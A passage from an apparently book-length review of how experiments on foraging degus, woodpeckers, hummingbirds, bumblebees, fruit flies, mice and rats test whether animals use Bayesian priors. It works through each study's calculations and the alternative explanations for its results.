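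A fixed-time forager would leave one and a half times as much food in the rich tray as in the poor one, the same ratio as at the start. An all-knowing forager would reduce the ratio to 1. According to Valone, the degus matched the fixed-time pattern on days 1 to 4. From day 5 to day 16 they took a larger share of the food in the rich tray but still left more there, as a Bayesian would. From day 17 they left equal amounts in both. The original paper's abstract gives slightly different dates, with the fixed-time pattern on the first two days, the Bayesian pattern after day 5 and the all-knowing pattern from day 15. The ratio varied a lot but fell significantly over the experiment.

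The degus had learned which tray held more food. By the last days, they usually visited the rich tray first. They also spent more time there early in each session and divided their time about equally by its end. This is a sensible way to forage, because the rich tray is the better choice only until the animal has depleted it to the level of the other.

It is less clear that the degus were Bayesian in the middle of the experiment. Valone suggests that by day 5 they had had the chance to learn how patches varied, but they could also have been learning the location of the rich tray. The same intermediate ratio would result if each degu remembered the location on some days and forgot it on others, or if some degus had learned it and others had not. For example, if half the degus left 3 grams in one tray and 2 grams in the other, and the other half left 2 grams in each, the averages would be 2.5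 and 2. These averages match the Bayesian pattern, although no individual degu followed it.

Vásquez Salfate and colleagues found that individual degus' giving-up densities (GUDs) tended to become more equal. That makes a simple mixture less likely, but a degu that remembered the location more reliably each day would show the same trend.

### When food comes in clumps

In nature, many patches hold little food or none, and a few hold a great deal. Ecologists call such food clumped. Olsson and Brown analysed an example in which patches hold 6 items on average, with a variance of 78. If a forager has found n items after searching for time t, the expected number remaining is

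(72n + 36) / [78(e^t − 1) + 6]

where t is measured so that the chance of finding any given item by then is 1 − e^(−t). On arrival, the forager expects 6 items. Once it has searched long enough to find a tenth of a patch's food on average, it should expect 2.5 more items if it has found nothing, but 7.4 if it has found one. A single find triples the estimate.

This is why a forager can do well to keep searching a patch that seems poor, as McNamara showed. Olsson and Brown call this advantage the foraging benefit of information. They measure it as the intake rate the forager can expect over the rest of its visit, if it leaves at the best time, minus the rate it can expect now. The forager should leave when its current expected rate plus this benefit falls to the loss from staying, which includes the energy it uses, the danger it faces and the opportunities it misses elsewhere. A forager that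 ignores the benefit abandons many rich patches because it was unlucky at the start.

The benefit is largest early in the visit and shrinks as the forager becomes surer of the patch's type. The forager should therefore accept a very low current return at first and demand more later, so that on average it leaves more food after long visits than after short ones. Olsson and Brown recommend testing this relation when food is clumped, because the test uses quantities the forager can respond to. They consider a comparison of rich and poor patches more ambiguous.

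In one model, the amount of food a Bayesian forager leaves does not keep rising with the amount at the start. The forager overuses poor patches, underuses moderately rich ones and uses very rich ones about correctly, because it soon recognises them. An experimenter who compared a moderately rich patch with a very rich one could therefore find more food left in the moderately rich one and mistake the Bayesian for an assessor.

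A Bayesian can also look like a fixed-time forager. If items are scattered independently, finding one doesn't help a forager estimate how many others there are. The best Bayesian rule is then to spend the same time in every patch. The quail may have been unable to judge patches, or they may have carried over a prior from an environment where judging them was useless.

Olsson and Brown predict that Bayesian foragers should be most common among animals that eat heavily clumped food. In 2006 they knew of only two apparently Bayesian foragers whose natural food distribution anyone had measured, the lesser spotted woodpecker and the red knot, and both ate clumped prey.

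### When there are only two kinds of patch

Most experiments use two kinds of patch because these are easy to set up. Olsson showed that this changes the predictions again. If poor patches hold 10 items and rich ones hold 20, a forager that finds an eleventh item knows for certain that it is in a rich patch, and can behave like an all-knowing forager from then on. It could never be certain if the food were clumped in the usual way.

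As a result, when rich patches are rare, they should fall into two groups, those the forager recognised and used correctly and those it mistook for poor patches and left early. Neither an all-knowing forager nor one that spends a fixed time in each patch would produce two groups. If rich patches are much better than poor ones, a Bayesian should also leave less food behind in poor patches after longer visits. The more food it has found, the closer it is to proving that the patch is rich, so the more willing it is to continue. The prediction for clumped food is the opposite, so an experimenter has to know which kind of environment the animal expects.

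When the two kinds of patch hold similar amounts of food, a Bayesian forager may not favour the rich ones. If they hold 13 and 17 items, for example, finding an item gives the forager little information about which kind of patch it is in, but leaves one fewer item to find. A forager that finds food quickly therefore leaves sooner, and in Olsson's model it takes a larger share of the food in poor patches than in rich ones. The paired-patch table has no row for this pattern, although the forager is following the best Bayesian rule.

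Olsson's model also shows that pairing the patches does not completely remove the influence of goals. If foraging is dangerous, the animal needs a high return to stay, so it leaves sooner, learns less about each patch and makes larger errors in both directions. Two animals with the same prior could therefore leave different gaps between rich and poor patches because one is more afraid. To test this, an experimenter could put one pair of trays in a safe place and another in a risky one. Olsson notes that data from Meyer and Valone seem to agree with the prediction, but Meyer and Valone compared different periods, and the animals' needs may have changed between them.

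In a more extreme design, half the patches hold one item and half hold 29. Suppose the forager again needs the return it would get from a patch with seven items left. It should leave quickly if it finds nothing, wait about twice as long if it finds one item, and stay until about seven remain if it finds more than one. It should then take the single item from about 11% of the poor patches and leave about 3% of the rich ones untouched. If it needed a much lower return, it would empty 30% of the poor patches and leave almost no rich ones untouched.

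### How long uncertainty lasts

The size of these errors depends on how quickly a forager can work out how rich its surroundings are. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, calculated this for many environments. They started with an animal choosing a habitat so large that its own feeding hardly depletes it. Each find raises the odds that the habitat is rich, and time without a find lowers them.

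Suppose rich habitats yield two food items a minute and poor ones yield one, and the two are equally common. Each find doubles the odds that the habitat is rich, and each minute of searching divides those odds by about 2.7. If the animal leaves once the probability that the habitat is rich has fallen to 10%, it will spend about seven minutes in each poor habitat and will leave one rich habitat in nine. If it leaves at 25%, it will spend about three and a half minutes in each poor habitat but will leave a third of the rich ones. With five minutes of travel between habitats, it will take about 15 minutes on average to settle in a rich habitat under the 10% rule and 17 under the 25% rule. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that the animal should wait for stronger evidence before leaving when travel takes longer or when the two kinds of habitat are easier to tell apart.

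Kilpatrick and colleagues then let the animal deplete the patch. When patches held few items, even an ideal Bayesian stayed longer in poor ones and left rich ones earlier than a forager that knew the patch type on arrival. As the number of items grew, the difference disappeared, because the animal had time to identify the patch before it needed to leave. These results assume that the forager knows the yield of each patch type in advance and leaves when the rate at which it expects to find food falls to a fixed level. Kilpatrick and colleagues accept that this may not be the best rule for patches that run down.

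Their result makes the middle period of the degu experiment harder to explain. Suppose the trays held 150 and 100 pieces of food. A degu that searched the rich tray at random until it had found half the food would have 75 pieces. After the same amount of searching, a degu is over 300,000 times more likely to have found 75 pieces in the rich tray than in the poor one. A Bayesian that knew the two possible amounts would have almost no doubt about which tray it was in, and should leave nearly equal amounts in both. If the trays held at least this much food and the degus were Bayesian, they must have had a much vaguer prior than the experiment justified, or have been poor at tracking how much they had searched.

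### Other ways to produce the same pattern

The method depends on random search, and at least one of the nine species does not search at random. Price and Correll (2000), in *Depletion of seed patches by Merriam's kangaroo rats*, watched six experienced kangaroo rats forage in seed trays in the laboratory. The animals searched more systematically than they would have by chance. They collected seeds at a steady rate for about 200 seconds, until they had taken 60% to 80% of them, and then slowed down.

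When an animal searches systematically, equal giving-up densities no longer mean equal returns. If it has searched exactly half of a 12-gram tray, 6 grams remain, but the unsearched half is as rich as it was at the start. That tray still offers a better return than an untouched 8-gram tray, although it holds less food.

In the field, single kangaroo rats took seed from trays over several visits, and took less each time. On the first visit they took 66% of the seed, or 1.98 grams, which was less than their cheek pouches could hold. In the laboratory, kangaroo rats were still collecting seeds at the full rate after taking this much. The field animals therefore left before their rate of return had dropped, which the marginal value theorem does not predict, and the final giving-up density (GUD) resulted from several decisions to leave. Price and Correll advise researchers to test the assumptions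 behind GUDs before relying on them.

Repeated visits also allow an animal to equalise two trays without a prior. It can sample both, feed at the better one and switch when the other becomes better. It will look all-knowing if it compares the trays accurately, but may look Bayesian if it makes mistakes or switches too rarely. Similarly, an animal that can smell exactly how much seed each tray holds will leave equal amounts, while one that can smell only roughly how much will leave a pattern somewhere between the all-knowing and fixed-time ones.

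Even an animal that knows exactly what each tray holds can produce the Bayesian pattern if it sometimes leaves at the wrong moment. Suppose it searches both trays down to 2 grams on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day a noise drives it away when half the food is left. That day it leaves 6 grams in the rich tray and 4 in the poor one. Over the ten days it leaves an average of 2.4 grams in the rich tray and 2.2 in the poor one, so it has taken a larger share of the rich tray's food but also left more behind.

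Leaving times vary a great deal. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, attribute much of the variation to chance in each decision. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* notes that staying too long in a patch can result from Bayesian inference or from an animal compensating for its own variable behaviour.

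These alternatives remain possible because the paired-patch test shows only which tray has more food left and whether the animal favoured the rich one. With 12 and 8 grams at the start, any ratio of GUDs between 1 and 1.5 counts as Bayesian. Bayes' theorem predicts a particular ratio from the prior, search efficiency and required return, but the test does not check it. The boundaries between categories also depend on sample size. Researchers call a forager all-knowing when they cannot detect a difference between the GUDs, and fixed-time when they cannot detect a change from the starting ratio. With few animals or very variable ones, they could put a Bayesian forager in either category.

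A stricter test would change how common rich patches are without changing the patches themselves. Olsson's model predicts that all-knowing and fixed-time foragers will leave the same amounts of food as before, provided they need the same return to stay. A Bayesian forager should change its behaviour even in a patch identical to one it searched before. If rich patches become rare, it should be more likely to give up on one by mistake, and if they become common, it should search poor patches for longer.

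## Teaching animals different priors

Experimenters can train groups of animals in environments where rich patches are more or less common, then watch how the groups search identical patches. If one group gives up after three empty holes and the other after six, the difference must come from the training, because both have seen the same thing in the present patch. Valone calls this perhaps the strongest way to investigate Bayesian estimation in animals. Like the test in which foxes become three times as common, it can reveal a change in belief even if nobody can measure the animal's prior or stakes.

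But training can change more than the prior. An animal that has spent weeks among rich patches may be better fed and may expect more food elsewhere. It may also have formed a habit that suits its environment without learning how patches vary.

### Woodpeckers and empty logs

In *Downy Woodpecker Foraging Behavior*, Lima (1984) let free-living woodpeckers feed from the 24-hole artificial trees described earlier, small logs that all looked alike. The birds trained for weeks and visited dozens of logs in each of three environments. Half the logs in every environment were empty. The others had food in all 24 holes in the first environment, 12 in the second and six in the third. Lima then counted how many holes the birds opened in an empty log before leaving.

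In the first environment, a single empty hole proves that the log is empty. In the second, a log with food has empty holes in the first three places with probability

12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 = 10.9%

Because empty logs and logs with food are equally common, the posterior probability that the log is empty after three blanks is 1/(1 + 0.109), or about 0.90. In the third environment, six blanks have a probability of 13.8% in a log with food, so the posterior is about 0.88.

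| Holes with food in a stocked log | Most efficient number of blanks before leaving | Probability that the log is empty at that point | Blanks before leaving, average for the birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.90 | about 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.88 | about 6 |

Green gives the share of empty logs in the second environment as 60%, while Valone gives 50%. With Green's figure, the posterior after three blanks would be 0.93, and three would still be the best number.

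Lima describes the agreement as only qualitative, although the averages look close to the predictions. The model predicts that a bird will leave every empty log in an environment after the same number of blanks, but the woodpeckers varied a good deal. Their most common number matched the prediction in two of the three environments. Lima suggests that they counted poorly, that they were checking whether conditions had changed, or that their behaviour was partly random. Randomness is plausible, since Scholey and colleagues found random variation in the leaving decisions of both people and rats.

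The variation reduced the woodpeckers' food intake only slightly. Lima found that the standard deviation of the number of blanks in the second environment was 43% of the mean, yet Green calculated that the birds found food at more than 94% of the best possible rate. Leaving after four blanks instead of three would reduce a bird's intake by only about 0.2%, if half the logs are empty, travel takes as long as searching four holes, and the bird searches a log to the end once it finds food. So searching one extra blank is poor evidence that the birds had the wrong prior.

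Lima got similar results from starlings in the laboratory. The most common numbers of blanks often matched the best ones, but the birds again varied. Pigeons did worse in a version of the task that used pecking keys. They correctly visited fewer empty feeders when the stocked patches held more food, but still visited far more than the best number.

### A rule that needs only the average

Lima's three environments differed in how the food was distributed and also in average richness, with means of 12, six and three items per log respectively. A bird should leave an unpromising log sooner if it can do better elsewhere, so a woodpecker could have responded to its average intake alone.

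A woodpecker could decide when to abandon a new log by remembering only how quickly it had been finding food. It would leave once it had searched for as long as it usually takes to find one item, including travel. Under the same assumptions about travel and search as before, an efficient bird finds an item in the time it takes to search 1.4 holes in the first environment, 3.1 in the second and 6.9 in the third. A bird using this rule would therefore open roughly 1, 3 and 7 empty holes before leaving, which is about as close to the observed averages as the Bayesian prediction.

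The birds' behaviour in stocked logs is better evidence against the rule. A woodpecker that applied a fixed limit throughout its visit would leave many half-full logs after meeting three blanks in a row, even if it had already found food. Lima compared the birds' behaviour with a fixed giving-up time and other simple rules that biologists had suggested, and concluded that the woodpeckers used something more sophisticated. They clearly treated some logs as stocked and others as empty. But the shift from one to four to six blanks, which biologists usually cite as the main result, does not by itself show that the birds had learned how the logs varied.

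The birds may also have been less hungry in the first environment, and so less willing to work for another seed, because its logs held four times as much food on average as logs in the third. Later experimenters dealt with both problems by giving their groups different distributions with the same average.

### The same average with a different spread

Valone tested free-living black-chinned hummingbirds on patches of 12 artificial flowers. In a simple environment, half the patches had nectar in two flowers and half had it in five. In a complex environment, the number ranged from zero to seven, with each number equally common. In both environments, patches averaged 3.5 flowers with nectar. Each bird spent one to three weeks in one of the environments and visited dozens of patches.

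Valone measured how many empty flowers a bird would probe before leaving a patch. A bird that judged a patch only by what it had found there should become more patient as it found more nectar. Valone reasoned that a bird that knew the distribution should instead become less patient, because a patch can hold only a limited number of rewards and each find leaves one fewer.

In the simple environment, six of the seven birds became less patient as they found more, and the relationship was statistically significant in four. In the complex environment, two birds became significantly less patient and three became significantly more patient. Valone's 1990 dissertation concludes that the hummingbirds were Bayesian in predictable environments but relied much more on the current patch in unpredictable ones.

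The three patient birds may have been better Bayesians than this implies. Suppose a bird has searched eight of the 12 flowers, never probes the same one twice, and knows the distribution. Bayes' theorem gives these averages for the number of rewards in the last four flowers:

| Rewards found so far | Simple environment | Complex environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
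| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | – | 0.8 |
| 7 | – | 0 |

In the complex environment, the expected number rises until the bird has found four rewards, because patches vary so much that each reward found is good evidence that the patch is rich. Nearly nine birds in ten would have found four or fewer by this point. A Bayesian should therefore usually become more patient as it finds nectar there, but so should a bird with no knowledge of the distribution, so we can't tell the two kinds of bird apart in this environment. The two birds that became less patient need explaining, and they may have expected every patch to be about average.

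The simple environment is a better test. There, the expected number of remaining rewards mostly falls as the bird finds more, but it jumps at the third reward, which proves that the patch started with five. An experimenter could look for that jump in the bird's patience. A steady loss of patience could just mean that the bird is less hungry because it has more nectar in its crop. Hunger alone would not explain why three birds became more patient after finding nectar in the complex environment, but it could have contributed to the result in the simple one.

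### Bumblebees and the second reward

Biernaskie, Walker and Gegear designed an experiment in which finding a reward should have opposite effects in two environments. They trained bumblebees on patches of 12 artificial flowers. In the uniform environment, every patch had five rewards. In the high-variance environment, half the patches had one and half had nine, so the average was also five. Each bee visited at least 45 patches over two or three hours.

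Suppose a bee finds its first flower empty and its second one full. In the uniform environment, four rewards remain in ten flowers, so the next flower has a 40% chance of holding one. If it does, the chance for the flower after that drops to 33%. In the high-variance environment, the bee can be 71% sure that the patch is rich, and the next flower has a 57% chance of holding a reward. If it does, the patch must be rich, so seven rewards remain in the last nine flowers and the chance rises to 78%.

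The bees in the uniform environment became steadily more likely to leave as they found more rewards. Those in the high-variance environment were least likely to leave just after the second reward, as predicted. On average, the bees collected rewards at about 80% of the best possible rate, which is good after a few hours of training.

When the experimenters then moved both groups of bees to a common test environment, each group kept behaving in the way that had suited its training. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups still in different environments. Both groups now faced the same patches and food supply, so the difference in their behaviour must have come from memory.

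A change of goal cannot easily explain the result. If the bees in one group were hungrier or expected more food elsewhere, they would require a better or worse return to stay, both after the first reward and after the second. That could make a bee more willing to leave throughout the visit, but it would not change the second reward from a reason to leave into a reason to stay.

Training might still alter an animal's preferences. Bacon et al., in *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, report that earlier experience affects how rufous hummingbirds respond to variable rewards. A group trained in a variable environment might therefore become more tolerant of variability in general. This worry is more serious for Valone's hummingbirds than for the bumblebees, because after the second reward a bee in the high-variance environment knows exactly how much food remains. A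 preference for uncertain patches would give it no reason to be most persistent then.

### Learning what usually comes next

Training can teach an animal what tends to happen after it finds food without teaching it anything about types of patch. For example, a bee could learn how often a full flower is followed by another.

| Last flower | Chance of a reward next, uniform environment | Chance of a reward next, high-variance environment |
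|---|---|---|
| Full | 36% | 65% |
| Empty | 45% | 25% |

These are averages for a bee that searches the flowers of a patch in random order. A bee that remembered only the last flower could learn to become more likely to stay after a reward in one environment and less likely in the other. Such a rule is plausible, because bumblebees gathering nectar from wild bergamot decide whether to leave mainly by the last flower they probed. In the wild, a small reward makes them more likely to leave, so the bees in the uniform environment would have had to learn the reverse.

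But a bee with this rule would respond to every reward in the same way, and the high-variance bees were especially persistent after their second reward. They must have been sensitive to how many rewards they had found, or to something closely related, such as the time since they arrived. A bee that learned what usually follows the first reward, the second and so on could match the Bayesian prediction completely. Like the squirrel that McNamara and colleagues describe, it would not need to know that there are distinct types of patch.

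Pigeons may use an even simpler rule. Roche, Stubbs and Glanz (1996), in *Assessment and Choice*, gave pigeons a patch in which the chance of food dropped in steps. When the chance in the latest step was 4%, the birds' giving-up times seemed to depend heavily on what had happened during that step. When it was 6%, this effect disappeared. A model in which a pigeon simply compares its estimated chance of food in the patch with its chance elsewhere predicted both results.

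Lima's results could have the same explanation as the bees'. In the environment with 12 stocked holes, a woodpecker that had opened three empty holes would go on to find food in only about one log in ten, and it could learn this directly. Valone accepts that neither the hummingbird nor the bumblebee experiment rules out other ways of using information.

An experimenter could test whether animals learn more than what usually comes next by teaching them the types of patch and the frequency of each type separately. Bees could first feed on equal numbers of blue patches, which hold one reward, and yellow patches, which hold nine. One group could then watch a series of patches through a screen, three quarters of them yellow, while another group watched a series that was three quarters blue. Finally, both groups would search patches with no colour.

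If a bee then finds an empty flower followed by a full one, that sequence is about 2.5 times as probable in a rich patch as in a poor one. A Bayesian bee from the first group should be 88% sure that the patch is rich, and one from the second group only 45% sure. Both groups would have the same feeding history, so neither hunger nor a learned sequence of rewards could explain a difference between them. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because bees may not treat patches behind a screen as a guide to patches they can visit.

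### Male fruit flies and the females they have seen

Mate choice allows a similar test. In Gowaty and Hubbell's switch point theorem, an animal meets potential mates one at a time, recognises how good each is, and uses its knowledge of the population to decide which to accept. Suppose mating with a large female gives a male 100 offspring and mating with a small one gives him 60. Mating takes 20 minutes, and finding the next female takes five. If three quarters of the females are large, he gains 3.75 offspring a minute by accepting only large ones and 3.6 by accepting all. If only a quarter are large, he gains 2.5 by being selective and 2.8 by accepting all.

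Balaban-Feld and Valone raised male fruit flies where they could see females but not mate with them. Depending on the group, 75%, 50% or 25% of these females were high-quality. Each male then had one high-quality and one low-quality female to court. Males from the 75% group were the most selective and strongly favoured the large, high-quality female, while those from the 25% group were the least selective. The direction of this difference agrees with the theorem, but the experiment did not test whether the males changed their behaviour by the right amount.

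Sinclair, Lisa and Pischedda (2021), in *Does sexual experience affect the strength of male mate choice*, note that male fruit flies court a female more if she resembles earlier mates and less if she resembles females that rejected them. The males in Balaban-Feld and Valone's experiment were kept from mating and had no such experience, which rules out this simpler explanation of their behaviour. They could still have come to prefer the kind of female they had seen most often, which would produce the same order of selectivity. On its own, this preference would also make males from the 25% group court the small female more than the large one, which the theorem does not predict.

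A more basic problem is that the males chose between a large and a small female presented together. In the example above, a male given that choice does best to court the large one, however common large females are elsewhere. His prior matters when he meets a small female alone and must decide whether to court her or keep looking. It could also matter in a paired choice if courting the large female were riskier or took longer, but the experimenter would then have to measure that difference to know what a Bayesian male should do. Offering each male a single small female would have been a more direct test.

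Experimenters also can't assume that males prefer large females. In *Variation in Male Mate Choice in Drosophila melanogaster*, Edward and Chapman (2013) repeated an earlier study's methods with flies from a different laboratory stock and found that the males preferred smaller, less fecund females. They attribute the different result to evolved differences between the stocks. In a stock like theirs, a male raised among many large females might become less selective for reasons unrelated to any error in his beliefs.

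Poissonnier, Danchin and Isabel (2024) found in *Male attractiveness in fruit flies is influenced by previous exposure of females* that the males a female fruit fly has previously encountered affect how attractive she finds later ones. They had reasoned that a medium-quality male is a good choice only if better males are unavailable. The result is consistent with females learning the distribution of males, but a female might also find a male more attractive merely because he contrasts with worse ones. Shankar, Lev and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to Rivals Does Not Affect Male Mate Choice in Drosophila melanogaster*, housed males with or without rivals and found no effect on their preference for large females. Social experience in general therefore does not seem to make males more or less choosy, although rivals give a male information about competition, not about how females vary.

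### Newer experiments

More recent researchers have mostly let each animal's environment change over time instead of training separate groups. This is closer to natural conditions, but makes it harder to tell what the animal expected at any given moment.

*Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* describes a patch-leaving task for mice in which the travel time and the rate of depletion varied, sometimes predictably and sometimes at random. Simple rules of thumb could not explain how long the mice stayed in a patch. The best explanation was a version of the marginal value theorem in which a mouse uses the timing of recent rewards to update its estimate of the environment, with a Bayesian estimator whose prior also changes. The researchers inferred the prior by fitting a model to the behaviour, whereas Lima and Biernaskie's group knew which distribution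 each animal had experienced. The mouse study therefore describes the form of the updating more precisely, but its result depends more on the model's other assumptions.

Hummingbirds also adjust how they explore as they learn how their environment works. *Learning when to learn* tracked five birds through more than 3,400 visits to flowers whose rewards stayed in the same places during a session but moved from day to day. Information was therefore most useful at the start of each session. At first the birds explored more as a session went on, the opposite of the best pattern, but they changed this pattern over repeated sessions. They could have learned when exploring was useful without learning how often rewards moved.

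Bumblebees show the limits of such learning. In *Sampling and tracking a changing environment* (2017), bees changed their choices when the researchers varied how quickly conditions changed and how large the possible rewards were, but not always in the way that would have brought them the most food. As with Lima's birds, an animal can respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

Hunger is the easiest part of the goal to manipulate. *Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study* describes an experiment that did this with the nematode worm *C. elegans*. All the worms first spent about 24 hours on dense patches of bacteria. Researchers then moved 28 worms straight to thinner patches, and another 28 after three hours without food, so the groups had similar experience of rich patches but differed in hunger. A model that included both hunger and the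 patches a worm had met predicted well when the hungry worms would start to exploit a patch. Researchers who train animals on different distributions could also compare fed and hungry animals within each trained group. If three hours without food changed behaviour as much as the training did, a difference between the trained groups would be weak evidence about their priors unless the groups had been kept equally well fed.

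## Trained laboratory tasks with known odds

In a laboratory task, an experimenter can set every probability an animal faces and record thousands of its decisions. Researchers can then calculate what a Bayesian would do on each trial, whereas in the experiments with woodpeckers and bees they mostly predicted averages or the direction of a change. Many laboratory tasks also give the same reward for a correct choice on either side. An animal that values the two rewards equally should choose the side it thinks is more probable, so researchers can infer its belief from its choice without the ambiguity that the hare's fear of foxes created.

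### When a mouse should change feeders

Balcı, Freestone and Gallistel (2009) gave mice a task in which the best decision depends on the odds and on the mouse's errors in judging time. Dambrot (2012), in *Of mice and mental models*, describes a later version by Kheifets and Gallistel. A mouse pokes its nose into a hopper to start a trial, and two feeding hoppers light up. On short trials, one of them, the short hopper, gives a pellet after 3 seconds. On long trials, the other gives one after 9 seconds. The mouse gets no signal of which kind of trial it is in. It gets no food if it leaves the short hopper too early on a short trial, or stays there too long on a long one.

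The mouse should start at the short hopper and move to the long one at some point in between. With a perfect clock, it would move just after 3 seconds. Real mice misjudge time, and their errors grow in proportion to the interval, so they need a margin of safety on both sides. If p is the share of short trials, the average number of pellets per trial is

p × P(leaves after 3 s) + (1 − p) × P(leaves before 9 s)

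Suppose a mouse's leaving times follow a normal distribution around its target, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the target.

| Share of short trials | Best target | Pellets per 100 trials at the best target | Pellets per 100 trials if the target is always 5.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 s | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| 50% | 5.6 s | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 90% | 6.5 s | 98.0 | 97.1 |

A mouse that times more precisely should adjust its target less. If the standard deviation of its timing is only 15% of the target, its best target moves from 5.6 to 6.2 seconds as the share of short trials rises from 10% to 90%.

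*Optimal temporal risk assessment* (2011) reviews work in which Balcı and colleagues estimated each mouse's timing error from the spread of its leaving times and used it to calculate the mouse's best target. The mice obtained 99% of the food they could have obtained given their timing error. People doing a similar task achieved 98%.

The 99% figure is weak evidence that the mice tracked the odds, because in the table, a mouse that always aimed for 5.6 seconds and never noticed how common short trials were would also get at least 99% of the possible food. The changes in the mice's targets are better evidence. When Balcı and colleagues plotted the mice's actual targets against the best ones, the slope was 1.05, whereas a mouse that ignored the odds would have had a slope near zero. The change in target is also easier to interpret than the target itself, because the target, like the hare's threshold,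 depends on what the mouse values as well as on the odds it expects.

### Too few missed pellets

The mice could have found good targets by trial and error. Gallistel told Dambrot that trial and error can lead to nearly optimal behaviour in the long run, as can estimating probabilities, so an experimenter has to look at what happens just after the odds change. He and Kheifets found that the mice's leaving times shifted abruptly.

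In *Adapting without reinforcement* (2012), Kheifets and Gallistel argue that the mice had missed too few pellets to explain the shift. The table shows why this is plausible. If short trials rise from 50% to 90%, a mouse that keeps its old target of 5.6 seconds loses only about one pellet in 100 trials, so it would need a very long time to discover from its losses that a later target was better. A mouse that tracks which kind of trial it meets can detect the change quickly, because after about eight trials, on average, the evidence favours 90% over 50% by 20 to 1. If the share rose only to 60%, equally strong evidence would take about 150 trials. In later experiments with this task, mice took longer to respond to changes that were harder to detect.

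The speed of the change is therefore strong evidence against trial and error, because of the same flatness that makes the 99% weak evidence. The speed doesn't rule out every simple rule, though. A mouse could keep a running average of how often food had appeared at the short hopper and stay there longer when the average was high. If it gave recent trials enough weight, its target would also move within a few trials, though it would tend to drift rather than jump.

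*Mice plan decision strategies based on previously learned time intervals* (2016) reports a related experiment. Mice first learned the intervals, the locations and the share of short trials while a signal showed which kind of trial was under way. In the test, they had to decide for themselves when to switch. The researchers concluded that the mice planned their switches from what they had already learned.

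Not all mice respond so well. *Probabilistic Information Modulates the Timed Response Inhibition Deficit in Aging Mice* compared young and old mice, some trained with 25% short trials and others with 75%. The average leaving time was 4.85 seconds with 25% short trials and 5.60 seconds with 75%, a difference in the right direction. But nearly all of it came from the old mice. Young and old mice left at the same time when short trials were rare, but the old mice left 1.29 seconds later than the young ones when short trials were common. The young mice had therefore hardly responded to the odds, though a mouse that times accurately has little reason to. An experimenter who saw only the overall average would have wrongly concluded that young mice made a similar adjustment.

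### Allowing for one's own errors

The switching task also requires the mouse to behave as if it knew how unreliable its clock is. The same requirement applies in a simpler task, in which an animal must wait a minimum time before responding and start again if it responds too early. *Individual optimization of risky decisions in duration and distance estimations* explains that an animal aiming for exactly the minimum would respond too early on half its attempts, so it should aim later, and by more if its timing is less precise. *Optimal temporal risk assessment* reports that rats and people do nearly as well as possible on this task, although not every animal in such experiments allows correctly for its own imprecision.

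Counting raises the same problem. In an experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *Eeny, meeny, miny, mice*, mice had to press one lever a set number of times before pressing a second, and had to start over if they switched too soon. They made more extra presses when the requirement was 40 than when it was 10, as they should if they lose count more easily at higher numbers.

Brunner and colleagues tested a similar decision in starlings, which fed at a patch that gave food at regular intervals and then ran out without warning. A bird with a perfect clock would have left as soon as one interval passed without food. The starlings waited about one and a half times the usual interval, whether it was long or short. A Bayesian whose timing error grows in proportion to the interval should do this, but a bird could do the same with a fixed rule of multiplying the usual interval by one and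 a half.

### Clicks that go out of date

An animal should give less weight to old evidence if the world may have changed since. In *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018) tested whether rats discount old evidence at the right rate. A rat put its nose in a central port and heard clicks from speakers on its left and right. At any moment, one speaker clicked about 38 times a second and the other about twice. In the main experiment, the speakers swapped roles at random, once a second on average. The clicks stopped after half a second to two seconds, and the rat earned a drop of water by going to the side that had the faster speaker at the end.

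Suppose the rat is 95% sure that the right speaker is the faster one, and then hears nothing for half a second. The silence tells it nothing, because the two speakers together click at the same rate whichever is faster, but they may have swapped in the meantime. The rat should now be only 67% sure. For a perfect Bayesian, the log odds in favour of the right speaker follow the rule

change in log odds = κ × (right clicks − left clicks) − 2h × sinh(log odds) × time

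Here κ is the logarithm of a single click's likelihood ratio, and h is the rate at which the speakers swap. The function sinh rises steeply, so a very confident rat should lose confidence quickly. If the speakers never swap, h is zero, and the rat should give every click equal weight.

The best rate of discounting also depends on how well the rat hears. With perfect hearing, a click from the right has a likelihood ratio of 38/2, or 19. Piet and colleagues used data from an earlier group of rats to estimate that a rat assigns about 35% of clicks to the wrong side. The likelihood ratio then falls to

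(38 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.35) / (2 × 0.65 + 38 × 0.35) = 1.74

Starting from even odds, a rat with perfect hearing would need one click to become 95% sure of the correct side. If it heard 35% of clicks on the wrong side, it would need one side to lead by more than five clicks, so it should listen over a longer period and discount old clicks more slowly.

Piet and colleagues estimated how much weight each of 14 rats gave to clicks at different times. The rats discounted old clicks much too slowly for an animal with perfect hearing, but at about the right rate for one with typical rat hearing. Glaze and colleagues had earlier found that people discounted evidence at the wrong rate. Piet and colleagues suggest that those people might have looked closer to optimal if the calculation of the right rate had allowed for sensory noise.

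When Piet and colleagues estimated each rat's hearing separately, they found that the rats discounted slightly faster than the theoretical optimum. They then held the rest of each rat's fitted model fixed and searched for the discounting rate that would have earned it the most water. The best rates were close to the actual ones, and switching to them would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a rat, like the mice, can follow a somewhat wrong policy and lose almost no water.

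A rat could do almost as well without the full Bayesian formula by keeping a running count of right clicks minus left clicks and letting the count fade at a constant rate. In simulations with typical hearing, this simpler rule was right on 77.15% of trials and the full calculation on 77.34%, and the two made the same choice 97% of the time. Piet and colleagues showed that the rats discounted old clicks over the right timescale, which is compatible with either method, but didn't try to find out which one the rats used because the two perform so similarly.

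The strongest evidence that the rats had learned about their environment comes from an experiment in which Piet and colleagues moved four rats from speakers that swapped every two seconds on average to speakers that never swapped, and then back again. The rats discounted old clicks much less when the speakers never swapped, and went back to discounting them faster when the swaps resumed. The goal was the same throughout, so a change in goal cannot explain the difference.

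### Blocks that change without warning

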